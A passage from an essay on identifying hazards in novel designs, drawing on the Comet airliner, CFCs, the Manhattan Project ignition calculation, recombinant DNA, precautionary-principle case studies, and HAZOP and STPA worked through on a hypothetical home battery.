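After ten successes in ten attempts, the formula gives an 11/12 chance that the next attempt will succeed, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target. A company or an AI system whose ten designs were all safe would warrant the same modest confidence. The paper calls even this estimate optimistic, because the formula treats each new project as similar to the earlier ones.

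### Safer than what they replaced

Aviation history also contains evidence against the premise. Cosgrove writes that safety improved dramatically from around 1958, when jets began to replace propeller airliners. The jets had seen very little service, while the propeller airplanes had seen decades of it. If safety came only from experience with the same design, the switch to jets should have made flying more dangerous, at least for a time.

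The designers of the early jets had the record of military jets, and they had learned from the Comet's accidents to build structures in which one crack would not destroy the airplane. Littlewood and Strigini list other ways to gain confidence before a product enters service: well-tested theory, simple designs, prototypes, and structures built to withstand more stress than they will ever undergo. These methods work best for parts such as wings, which come steadily closer to failure as stress increases. They work less well for software, which can fail on one combination of inputs and run correctly on all the others.

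Early jets were also far less safe than later ones. Cosgrove reproduces Boeing's industry accident figures, which show that jets crashed less and less often in the decades after 1960, as service experience accumulated. General knowledge and borrowed lessons were enough to make a new kind of airliner safer than the old kind, but the industry needed decades of its own failures to approach one in a billion.

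## Hazards that came with new technologies

The Comet's designers had no earlier jet airliner to learn from. Other technologies were also introduced without a hazard catalog, and some did serious harm that nobody checking them had looked for. How much the missing catalog contributed to the harm depends on who could have known about the hazard at the time.

| Kind of hazard | Who could have known | What would have helped |
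|---|---|---|
| Ignored | People in the same field, who had already listed it | Acting on the list |
| Known elsewhere | Specialists in another field | Bringing those specialists into the check |
| Unasked | Anyone able to work it out from known science, though nobody tried | Giving someone the job of asking, and time to calculate |
| Unknown | Nobody, because the necessary science did not exist | Research, monitoring, and a release that people can reverse |

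Ignored hazards do not support the argument about catalogs, because they were already listed and people failed to act on them. The other kinds support it to different degrees. The premise that only experience can supply the list is strongest for unknown hazards and weakest for hazards known elsewhere, which the right specialist could quickly add.

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published two volumes of case histories titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter that sums up the first volume, gives examples of ignored hazards. Between 1898 and the 1920s, people gave clear warnings about asbestos and recommended studies of deaths, yet nobody systematically monitored workers' health. When manufacturers eventually replaced asbestos, they first tried other fibrous minerals that shared some of its harmful properties, such as fiber size.

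The case for introducing the gasoline additive MTBE rested on knowledge of engines, combustion and air pollution. It was known elsewhere that MTBE persists in groundwater and makes water taste and smell bad, but the people deciding largely disregarded this. By contrast, the harm that the drug DES did to the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy was a complete surprise.

The agency defines "institutional ignorance" as cases where relevant information exists somewhere in society but does not reach the people deciding, and "societal ignorance" as cases where nobody has it. It finds institutional ignorance in most of its case studies and societal ignorance in many. By that count, a thorough search of existing knowledge would have caught a good share of these hazards.

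A hazard's place in the table also depends on the date. CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, passed through all four rows.

### A refrigerant that passed its tests

Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases that could burn, corrode metal or poison people. General Motors, which made refrigerators through its Frigidaire division, asked Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline, to find something better. In the radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime*, Charles Kettering recalled the specification that the new gas must not burn, poison or irritate, and should not be expensive.

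Midgley and a colleague, Albert Henne, tested each candidate for boiling point, flammability and toxicity, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. They chose dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some in front of the American Chemical Society and put out a candle by exhaling on it.

At Midgley's suggestion, the US Bureau of Mines did serious testing of the gas. Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) summarized the results that May in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*. They noted that the public would be breathing the vapor of an organic fluorine compound for the first time. They also explained that the tests had focused mainly on health and explosion hazards because the new refrigerant was meant to reduce them. Based on this work and another laboratory's, the developers selected the gas for commercial use while the Bureau was still measuring what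 exposures would kill an animal. Production began in December 1930, according to the reference publisher Salem Press.

The developers had in effect based their list of hazards on the faults of the old refrigerants. The gas was excellent by that list, and later toxicity ratings grouped it with substances that cause no injury in two hours at a concentration of 20%.

The damage came from the same stability that made the gas safe in a kitchen. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, describes such compounds as inert in the lower atmosphere. They therefore last long enough to drift upward. F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist who later shared a Nobel Prize for this work, explained in his Nobel lecture that a CFC molecule has to reach roughly 25 to 30 kilometers before it meets ultraviolet light of the wavelengths it absorbs. Lower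 down, oxygen and ozone block that light. The light splits off a chlorine atom (Cl), which attacks ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Destroying ozone does not use up the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published the mechanism in *Nature* in 1974, more than 43 years after production of chlorofluorocarbons began.

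Some of this was already known by 1930. According to a University at Albany timeline, Walter Hartley attributed the missing ultraviolet in sunlight to ozone in 1881, Lord Rayleigh showed in 1913 that the absorption does not happen in the lower atmosphere, and G. M. B. Dobson began regular ozone measurements in 1924. A chemist in 1930 could also have asked where the gas would go after it leaked, since so little breaks it down.

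The missing part was how a trace of one gas can destroy a great deal of another. NOAA's *Milestones in the History of Ozone* dates the theory that hydrogen-based radicals destroy ozone to 1965, the same proposal for nitrogen oxides to 1971, and the first consideration of chlorine to 1974. Scientists therefore probably did not know about the damage in 1930. By about 1971, chemists had two similar mechanisms to reason from and could have asked about it, but they had not yet done so.

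Rowland started by asking where CFCs go. According to *The Ozone Layer* (2001), he was concerned that they were measurable even in unpolluted Arctic air, and he added to a grant application a proposal to follow them through the atmosphere.

The European Environment Agency agrees that CFCs before 1974 were "a very strong candidate for ignorance," but it also lists warnings that were available from the start. The compounds were artificial and new, they persisted, and they would spread everywhere. People could have deduced from those facts that any problem would take many years to go away, even without knowing what the problem would be. Persistence is a crude warning because many long-lasting substances are harmless, but it indicates how serious a mistake would be.

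Atmospheric chemists knew of the hazard to the ozone layer after 1974, but the agency judged that regulators neglected it until firm measurements arrived. A satellite program detected major ozone losses, but analysts set the readings aside as suspect. An experiment designed for another purpose confirmed the hole over Antarctica in 1985.

### Why the Comet's pressure tests misled

De Havilland, the Comet's manufacturer, knew it was going beyond earlier experience. The airplane had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time. The pressure inside its cabin therefore exceeded the pressure outside by about 8¼ pounds per square inch, roughly 50% more than was usual. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of the court that investigated the accidents, describes the company's checks.

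British rules required designers to plan for twice the cabin's working pressure difference. De Havilland designed for 2½ times the working difference and pressurized test sections of the cabin to twice it. Its engineers and the British regulator believed that a cabin that withstood twice the working difference undamaged would not later fail from fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

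Fatigue was already known, and Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* lists the belief that it was unknown as a misconception. Designers paid it little or no attention in the 1930s, according to Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015), but between 1949 and 1951 some transport aircraft wings failed unexpectedly early. Manufacturers then began to test wings by loading them repeatedly. The court found that until about mid-1952 people had not realized that pressure cabins might need similar precautions.

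In July 1953 De Havilland then began the right kind of test, repeatedly pressurizing the front section of a cabin to P. The section survived about 16,000 cycles, on top of 2,000 earlier ones, before a fatigue crack at the corner of a window ended the test. The company wanted the cabin to last 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a Comet broke up near Elba on January 10, 1954, killing all 35 people aboard, and another broke up near Naples on April 8, killing 21. A correspondent in *Readers letters*, published by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, says the cabins lasted 1,290 and 900 pressurization cycles. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, repeatedly pressurized a complete Comet in a water tank, and its cabin failed after about 3,000 cycles.

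The front section had lasted longer partly because engineers had already used it for the strength tests. Investigators estimated from strain gauges that the skin at the edge of a window corner carried about 43,000 pounds per square inch at pressure P. De Havilland's figure was 28,000, an average across two or three inches of skin. The company at first doubted the higher estimate because it implied a stress of 86,000 at 2P. The alloy's breaking strength was about 65,000, so the section should have broken at that pressure.

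It survived because the most heavily stressed metal stretched slightly and stayed stretched. When the pressure dropped, the skin around it sprang back and squeezed it. A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the corner could carry at most 65,000 and stretched at that level while the pressure rose to 2P. Then:

stress after the pressure is released = 65,000 − 86,000 = −21,000

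stress at the next application of P = −21,000 + 43,000 = 22,000

The minus sign means compression. On these assumptions the corner reached only 22,000 in each later cycle, about half of what a new cabin bore on every flight. Real metal doesn't follow these assumptions exactly, but the court's technical advisers described the same process and considered it at least part of the explanation. They also pointed out that the section was incomplete. A stiff bulkhead closed its open end, near the relevant windows, and may have changed the stresses there.

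De Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, had known that the earlier loading might lengthen the section's life, but thought 16,000 cycles gave enough margin to allow for this. The court considered his view reasonable given what was known at the time. Yet engineers already understood the effect in general terms, and some had deliberately used it to make structures more resistant to fatigue.

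The Comet's hazard was already known from wings and other structures, and by 1953 its makers were looking for it, but their test did not reveal the danger. This complicates the argument, because a catalog entry is only as useful as the test that goes with it, and a test can become unreliable when the design changes. Confidence in the 2P test came from cabins that operated at about two-thirds of the Comet's pressure. In 1956 British regulators began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

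### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

During the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, physicists considered an unprecedented hazard. The heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air react with one another, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance.

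Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the project, recalled in a 1991 interview that Edward Teller had given the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose work settled the question. Physics Forums user undefined314 reproduces the passage. The best-known account of the calculation is report LA-602, by Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates it to April 1946, nine months after the first test explosion, so it may include more than the physicists knew before the test.

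The method was to compare heating with cooling. For the burning to spread, the reactions in each newly heated region must release more energy than the region loses. Fast-moving nuclei pass energy to electrons, the electrons give it off as radiation, and most of the radiation escapes because air is so transparent. The physicists calculated a ratio:

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

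Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched and that each reaction would release a high amount of energy, 17.7 million electron volts. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, which troubled them, but reaching the worst temperatures would have taken bombs much larger than any under consideration, with volumes above 1,000 cubic meters. They calculated that electrons in a fireball that large would lose still more energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

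This case is strong evidence against the premise that hazard lists come only from experience. The physicists thought of the hazard without an accident to learn from, and they examined it using known physics. Wherever a measurement was missing, they used a value chosen to exaggerate the danger.

Few hazards suit this method so well, because the question was narrow and an energy balance could answer it even with rough numbers. Someone worried about CFCs in 1930 could not have done the same, because a pessimistic estimate of a reaction's speed doesn't help if nobody has thought of the reaction. The physicists acknowledged a similar gap in their own work, since they could not entirely exclude a more complicated way for the air to burn. They called for further research because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also noted that even a reaction that died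 out within a few hundred meters might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide, a hazard they had not set out to examine.

### Feared hazards that did not appear

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into living cells. They could easily imagine what might go wrong, but they had no equivalent of the energy balance for checking whether it would. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall fears that harmless microbes would acquire genes that conferred antibiotic resistance, produced dangerous toxins, or caused cancer.

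In July 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, and researchers everywhere observed it. The following February, scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. They had little data. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes one scientist, Philippe Kourilsky, who remembered the hazards and benefits as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance." He asked how anyone could find out the truth without experimenting and so taking at least a minimum of risk.

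The meeting concluded that research should go ahead under strict guidelines, despite outspoken opposition from some prominent participants. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that prohibited some lines of research and required both physical containment in secure laboratories and biological containment, which meant using microbes that would survive poorly outside them.

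Twenty years later, Berg and Singer reported that scientists had done millions of experiments without incident and had documented no hazard to public health. Biologists had also found that genes move between species in nature, which largely ended the fear of breaching a natural barrier. Regulators had relaxed the rules as knowledge accumulated, and by 1995 most such experiments were unregulated and some high schools included them in lessons.

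Berg and Singer are not neutral judges, since Berg was the first signatory of the 1974 call. A clean record under containment does not prove the same experiments would have been safe without it. But the record stayed clean as the rules loosened, which would be surprising if the feared hazards had been common.

Biologists had a catalog of imagined hazards and could learn which were real only by doing the experiments under precautions. The burden was modest, with a moratorium of about seven months followed by some years of restrictions, but some restrictions outlasted the fear. Berg and Singer complain that in 1995 plants with precise, known genetic changes still faced stricter requirements than conventionally bred plants, which probably carried unknown changes.

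### Counting missed hazards and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's first volume contained 14 case studies, none of them false alarms. The agency had looked for cases in which precautions later proved unnecessary but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. The agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges this gap and tries to fill it.

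In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and accepted only four as genuine, according to the news site PreventionWeb. The four were the planting of extra corn in 1971 in anticipation of losses to leaf blight, the mass vaccination of Americans in 1976 against a swine flu that did not return, the mistaken belief that saccharin causes cancer in people, and American reluctance to allow food irradiation. The Nature Institute quotes their conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced."

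Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but that figure doesn't measure how often warnings turn out to be false. The Scientific Alliance, a British group that thinks precaution has gone too far, explains part of the reason in a critique published by the Cambridge Network. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and scientists were highly confident that the risk was low. They classified many other cases as alarms that led to no regulation, or as undecided. The undecided cases included the claimed dangers of the MMR vaccine, years after researchers had discredited them.

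The critics are right about the definition. The MMR scare did damage without any regulator acting, because it led parents to leave children unvaccinated. Relaxing the definition would still not produce the false-alarm rate, because somebody had already called each of the 88 cases a false alarm. Estimating the rate would require warnings collected before anyone knew how they would turn out.

The case histories have their own bias. The European Environment Agency concedes that their authors have strong views and that most of them took part in the events they describe. For example, Joe Farman, who discovered the ozone hole, wrote the chapter on CFCs and related compounds. Meynen (2013), writing from the environmental side in *Late lessons from early warnings*, calls the second volume a must-read but objects that it divides hazards into separate chapters.

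Both volumes are better evidence of how people miss hazards than of how often they do. Britain identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. Officials relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves, and for years the government cited a lack of evidence while nobody was collecting any. Research to verify the belief began only in 1989, and it eventually showed that cows did pass the disease to their calves.

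### Why the cases do not give a rate

New technologies that kill people are better documented than harmless ones, because deaths lead to inquiries, lawsuits and histories. Suppose engineers introduce 1,000 new technologies, and 20 have a serious hazard that their checks missed. If historians write about 15 of those 20 and five of the 980 harmless ones, three-quarters of their cases are disasters, although the true rate is 2%. If 200 of the 1,000 had been harmful, historians with room for only 20 cases could still have chosen 15 harmful technologies and five harmless ones.

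Some of the bias instead makes new technologies look safer than they are. A survey in 1970 would have counted CFCs as a safe new technology after 40 years of use, and some technologies that seem harmless now may also have hazards that nobody has found yet. Surveys also miss the accidents that successful precautions prevented.

Abandoned designs are missing from the record too, and Freon was nearly one of them. According to Salem Press, Midgley had several bottles of the chemical needed to make the first sample, but only one was pure. By luck he used that one, and the product did not hurt the test animals. The impure bottles would have produced toxic gases along with the Freon. If he had used one of those, he might have dropped a compound that met his specification, and no list of false alarms would have included it.

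The two volumes together examine a few dozen hazards, but 100,000 chemicals are in commercial use, according to the preface to the 2013 volume. This doesn't show that the remaining chemicals are safe, because many have had little study. Researchers could estimate how often new technologies prove hazardous by choosing a group of them before looking at the outcomes, such as every refrigerant that reached the market between 1930 and 1960, and tracing the effects of each one.

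Without such a study, the cases show only that competent and honest people can check a new design and miss a serious hazard, as happened most clearly with CFCs. How much this should worry anyone approving designs made by AI depends partly on how often new designs hide such hazards, which is unknown, and on how many designs are adopted. If one new design in 1,000 hid a hazard on the scale of CFCs, adopting ten designs in a century would probably introduce none, while adopting 10,000 would introduce about ten on average.

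## Finding hazards without a history of failures

The Manhattan Project physicists considered whether a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, though no accident had prompted the idea. If engineers can do the same for ordinary designs, the list of hazards can come from something other than experience, and the argument's last premise is false. Engineers have two well-known methods for this, HAZOP and STPA. In both, a team starts from a description of how the design works and derives questions from the design's structure, so the team can begin before anything has been built.

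### How HAZOP works

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the British chemical company ICI. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met there three days a week for four months in the early 1960s to study the design of a new phenol plant. They searched the whole process for ways it might deviate from the plan and worked out what each deviation could lead to. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* dates the first guide to the method to 1977.

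The procedure has become more formal since then, as Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, describes. The team defines the system and its boundaries, and decides which problems to look for, such as injuries or pollution. It divides the design into sections, such as a tank or a length of pipe. For each section it picks the parameters that matter, such as flow or temperature, and combines them with a fixed set of guide words:

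guide word + parameter = deviation

Combining "no" with "flow", for example, gives the deviation "no flow". The team then works out the consequences of each deviation. If a deviation could lead to an accident, the team looks for every possible cause, lists the safeguards already in the design, and judges whether they are enough.

HAZOP makes the search finite by applying each guide word to each parameter in each section of the design. A design with five sections, five parameters and seven guide words has at most 175 deviations, and some of them, such as "reverse temperature", are meaningless. The team starts from one deviation in one place and follows its effects, so the search isn't limited to harms that have happened before, as it would be with a hazard catalog.

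### Guide words applied to a home battery

Suppose a company designs a home battery with an unfamiliar chemistry. Its cabinet hangs in the garage. A pump sends coolant past the cells, through a radiator outside the house and back. A sensor measures the temperature of the coolant as it leaves the cells. A software controller reads this sensor and commands the pump, the charger and the main switch between the battery and the house. The company knows from laboratory tests that the cells begin to heat themselves above 70°C. Nobody has sold a battery like this, so it has no accident record.

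OilfieldWiki's *Hazard and operability study* lists the standard guide words and their meanings. The table applies seven of them to the coolant.

| Guide word | Meaning | Question about the battery |
|---|---|---|
| No | The intended thing does not happen at all | If the coolant stops, hot coolant no longer reaches the sensor. How will the controller detect that the cells are overheating? |
| More | Too much of a quantity | If the pump runs too fast on a winter night, can the cabinet get so cold that water condenses on the electrical contacts? |
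| Less | Too little of a quantity | If the flow is weak, which cells overheat first, and does anything measure their temperature? |
| As well as | Something extra is present | If air gets into the loop, can a bubble settle beside one cell and stop the cooling there? |
| Part of | Something is missing | If the coolant contains too little antifreeze, will it freeze in the radiator? |
| Reverse | The opposite of what the designer intended | If an installer swaps the hoses, the sensor measures coolant fresh from the radiator. How hot can the cells get before the reading rises? |
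| Other than | Something else takes its place | If the owner refills the loop with tap water, which conducts electricity, what can a small leak do? |

An engineer needs to know how the loop works to ask these questions, but does not need to have heard of a battery fire. If the hoses are swapped, every part works and the sensor reading is accurate, but the controller gets no useful information about the cells.

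HAZOP may miss the harm a novel design does while working exactly as its designers intended. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes the method as an analysis of deviations from the design intent, and in such cases there may be no deviation to examine. Leaded gasoline, for example, harmed people while working as intended.

### Accidents in which no part fails

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, rests on a different theory of accidents, which Nancy Leveson of MIT explains in *An STPA Primer* (2013). Most older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, the brakes fail, the car does not stop, and it hits the car in front. Engineers using these methods therefore try to prevent accidents by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between the events. Leveson argues that this approach was adequate for simple electromechanical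 systems but not for systems full of software. A program can meet its requirements every time and still be dangerous because the requirements are wrong.

The STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) gives a harmless example in which every device worked as designed. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When drivers took the cars onto ferries and switched off the engines, the ferries' movement triggered the devices. Nobody could drive the cars off when the ferries docked, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

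The Mars Polar Lander is a more serious case. NASA expected it to land on December 3, 1999, and never heard from it again. John Casani, who chaired the board that investigated the loss, gave the probable sequence of events in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000). Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, after which the software would shut down the descent engines. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and tests showed that the jolt could produce a brief false signal of contact. The software read the sensors every hundredth of a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. It was supposed to ignore signals from above 40 meters, but it stored the false touchdown and shut down the engines when the lander reached that height.

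Casani put the lander's speed at that height at 13 meters per second. With Martian gravity at about 3.7 meters per second squared:

impact speed = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 meters per second

The lander would normally have touched down at 2.4 meters per second. It sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes but found the evidence for this one compelling.

Leveson and Thomas use the case to ask which component failed. The sensors behaved as such sensors normally do, and the engines responded correctly to their command. The software is harder to judge. Casani said its designers had not properly implemented the rule to ignore early signals. According to *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, the report of a separate inquiry, no software requirement called for clearing false signals before using the sensors. The program therefore met the requirements its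 programmers were given but not the mission's needs, so checking it against those requirements would not have revealed the problem.

Past experience even contributed to the accident. Sudden jumps in processor load had caused trouble on other missions, so the engineers had the software start reading the sensors well before landing to keep the load steady, a sensible precaution that exposed the lander to a different kind of failure. A system test might have revealed the false signals, but engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly, and they did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), the catalog entry that resulted from the accident, records that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for checking immunity to such signals.

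### The four steps of STPA

An STPA team begins by defining losses and hazards. A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a failed mission. STPA uses "hazard" narrowly, to mean a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it, and that the designers can do something about. A nuclear plant's release of radioactive material is a hazard, for example, but the wind around the plant is not, because the designers can't control it. For the battery, the losses might be injury or death, damage to the house, and loss of power. The hazards might be that the cells exceed 70°C, that the cabinet releases poisonous or flammable gas, and that the battery cannot supply the house during a power cut.

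The second step is to diagram the control structure, showing who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. The battery's owner chooses settings in an app, and the electricity company can request power at busy times. The controller commands the pump, the charger and the main switch, and the sensors send back readings. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram can by itself expose a flaw, such as two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same equipment. The owner might set the battery to stay full because a storm is coming while the electricity company tells it to discharge, and the designers may not have decided which command has priority.

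In the third step, the team identifies unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The table illustrates the four kinds with the controller's command to run the pump.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | The controller does not run the pump when the cells heat up while the battery is idle |
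| Giving the command leads to a hazard | The controller runs the pump after a hose has split, and coolant sprays over the contacts |
| The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller starts the pump after the cells have passed 70°C |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The controller stops the pump when charging ends, while heat is still moving out from the center of the cells |

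The last kind applies only to commands that have a duration. Giving a command in the wrong amount or direction counts as giving a command that leads to a hazard.

The fourth step is to derive loss scenarios, which explain how a loss could happen. The team asks why the controller might give an unsafe command, and why a safe command might have no effect or the wrong one. Many answers involve the controller's process model, its internal record of the state of the thing it controls. The controller might stop the pump too soon because the hoses are swapped and the recorded temperature is too low. This is a problem also found with HAZOP, but STPA reaches it from the other direction. The controller might restart after a software update and use a default temperature until the first reading arrives. It might also record the pump as running merely because it sent the command. Leveson and Thomas say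 this last flaw is common, especially where no feedback shows whether a command worked.

An STPA team can find another possible hazard by going through the commands to the main switch. An overheating battery could endanger the house wiring, so the controller disconnects it. But if the pump runs on house power and the battery is supplying that power during an outage, disconnecting the battery also stops the cooling. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar accident in 2013, when an aircraft battery malfunction also cut power to the smoke removal system. A team that knew of this accident could have found the home battery's problem by analogy, but an STPA team could find it without that knowledge by asking when "disconnect" is a dangerous command.

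STPA does not estimate probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that past data are useless for estimating likelihood when a system differs greatly from earlier ones, and they have seen project teams wrongly dismiss plausible hazards as extremely unlikely. A method that does not need failure rates is therefore attractive for a new kind of battery.

A control structure diagram shows commands and information but usually omits purely physical relationships, such as how close parts are to each other or how fire spreads. A team that relied on the diagram alone could miss the risk that one burning cell ignites the next.

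Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe control action "provably complete". The claim is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But each unsafe control action must also state a context, and no proof shows that a list of contexts is complete. The designers of the anti-theft device could have written "disables the car when the car is moving legitimately with its engine off", but they would still have had to think of ferries to see that this would happen every day.

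### What the team has to know already

Both methods depend on what people have already learned, although neither starts from an accident record. People have to name the losses before an STPA team can begin. The team can then take hazards from the handbook's appendix, which has examples from nuclear power, aviation, radiotherapy and cars. Leveson and Thomas write that hazards are often very similar within an industry, so a company can reuse its list with small changes. The radiotherapy list includes a dose that is wrong in amount, location or timing, which would cover the Therac-25 overdoses.

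These are hazard catalogs, though very general ones. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards, described without mentioning individual parts. The battery team could take "fire" and "excessive temperature" from the list for cars, and would rely on the control structure to derive specific questions from them.

The team also relies on experience with components when it looks for causes. To work out what could stop the coolant, members draw on what they know about pumps. Teikari points out that engineers generally know from operating experience and manufacturers' instructions how hardware fails, but usually lack such knowledge for software.

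Above all, the team needs a correct model of how the system works. ASEMS Online calls for a HAZOP team with substantial experience of the system or design, which is hard to assemble for something radically new. Leveson and Thomas report that in most industrial STPA projects, learning how the system works takes most of the time, and finding answers to "what if" questions that nobody had considered takes about another quarter. An analyst with a good method can raise these questions without knowing the system well, but needs people who do know it to answer them. In one factory project, the student who led the analysis knew STPA but little about the new manufacturing process, while the rest of the eight-person team knew their parts of the process but not STPA. They finished in about 300 person-hours.

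Engineers can identify a hazard and still dismiss it because they misunderstand the system, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander. Before the landing, more than 50 senior engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, prepared a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes, for the descent. It included a premature touchdown signal, but the engineers set that concern aside because of a description of the software and its testing. They learned only afterward that the software did not behave as intended.

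This also weakens the STPA handbook's claim that methods that break a system into parts or events cannot identify this kind of design flaw. The fault tree included the dangerous event, but not the software error that would produce it. An STPA team would have had to explain how the software could wrongly record a landing, which might have led someone to the stored signal, but the team could also have accepted the same reassuring description.

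### A reaction that is missing from the model

Suppose the battery's electrolyte, the material that carries charge inside each cell, slowly breaks down into a compound that nobody has noticed. The compound builds up by 0.2% of the electrolyte per year and has no effect until it reaches 2%, which takes ten years. After that, charging the cells turns some of it into a poisonous gas. The company tested its cells for one year, and its model treats the electrolyte as one substance with safe limits for voltage and temperature.

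A HAZOP team would come close to finding the problem. Combining the guide word "as well as" with the parameter "composition" gives the deviation "something else in the electrolyte". The team's chemists would suggest moisture and metal dust from the factory, both of which the company already controls. For "more pressure", they would ask what could produce gas inside a cell and answer overcharging and heat. The design has safeguards against these, so the team would mark both questions as settled.

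An STPA team would already have "the cabinet releases poisonous gas" on its list of hazards. The handbook includes changes to the controlled process over time among the causes to consider. The team would use the aging data it had, which might show the cells slowly losing capacity. The unsafe control action that exactly describes the danger would be "the controller charges the cells when more than 2% of the electrolyte has turned into the compound," but nobody could write that without knowing about the compound.

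Both teams would therefore miss the hazard, even though they had asked the general questions that cover it. A cautious member might note that nobody knows what the electrolyte will turn into after ten years, and request longer tests. That would be a benefit of the prompts. But the same doubt applies to the seals, glue, plastics and coolant, and neither method would help the team decide which of them needs a ten-year test.

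### Which unknowns the methods can reach

Leveson claims in the handbook that STPA lets engineers identify "unknown unknowns", things people don't know they don't know, early in development, when previously these came to light only in operation. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has done well in comparisons with older methods, but what the claim about unknown unknowns means depends on which ones it covers.

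The best case for HAZOP and STPA is an unforeseen interaction between parts that people understand. Before the team meets, nobody knows that disconnecting the battery can stop its cooling. One engineer knows when the main switch opens, and another knows where the cooling pump gets its power. Working through the commands gives them a reason to put the two facts together. The Mars Polar Lander was similar, because tests had already shown the false signals from its legs. For hazards like these, which nobody had asked about, HAZOP and STPA are strong evidence that premise 4 is too broad.

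Finding hazards known only to specialists in another field depends on who is on the team. A toxicologist on the battery team might recognize a dangerous gas that the electrical engineers would overlook.

The team can write down questions about hazards that depend on unknown physics or chemistry, but it cannot answer them by reasoning from the model, because the model does not include that physics or chemistry.

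Suppose engineers in 1930 had applied STPA to a refrigerator containing CFCs and had listed deaths, injuries and fires as losses, but not damage to the ozone layer. They would have considered a leak, consulted the tests showing that the gas did not burn or poison people at ordinary concentrations, and concluded that a leak was acceptable. No step of the method would have led them to the ozone layer. If they had also listed "environmental loss", one of the handbook's sample losses, they could have asked where the gas goes after it leaks, but they could not have traced the damage because the chemistry was still unknown.

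### Whether a short list of losses is enough

A defender of these methods could reply that people can list what they care about without foreseeing new causes of harm. New technologies mostly threaten things people already value. People do not want to be killed, injured or made ill, or to lose their homes, their money or a livable environment. The handbook's general list has only eight entries, and most would have made sense to an engineer a century ago. If the losses are stable, a team can work backward from them even when the design is radical.

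The reply is right about much of the list. Damage to the ozone layer increases skin cancer, and "people die or become ill" would have been on any list in 1930. But the engineers didn't know how a leaking refrigerator could lead to that loss. Like the most general entries in a hazard catalog, a list of losses gives little direction until someone connects it to a particular design.

The list is not completely stable either. The handbook's eight examples include "loss of sensitive information", which few engineers in 1930 would have listed for a household appliance. The list also depends on whom the team consults. Leveson and Thomas say that managers, regulators or customers may define the losses. People who live far from the product or are not yet born may have nobody to speak for them.

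A team can correct some omissions as it works. If it finds a dangerous command that matches none of its hazards, the handbook recommends that the team consider adding a hazard. This works when someone who sees the command recognizes the danger.

In Wentworth's fusion story, a short list of losses would probably have revealed the danger, as would a general list of hazards. The handbook's optional security prompts would be less useful, because they cover adversaries who interfere with a system's commands, signals and operation, and do not specifically mention someone who rebuilds the system as a weapon.

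### Designs that nobody can explain

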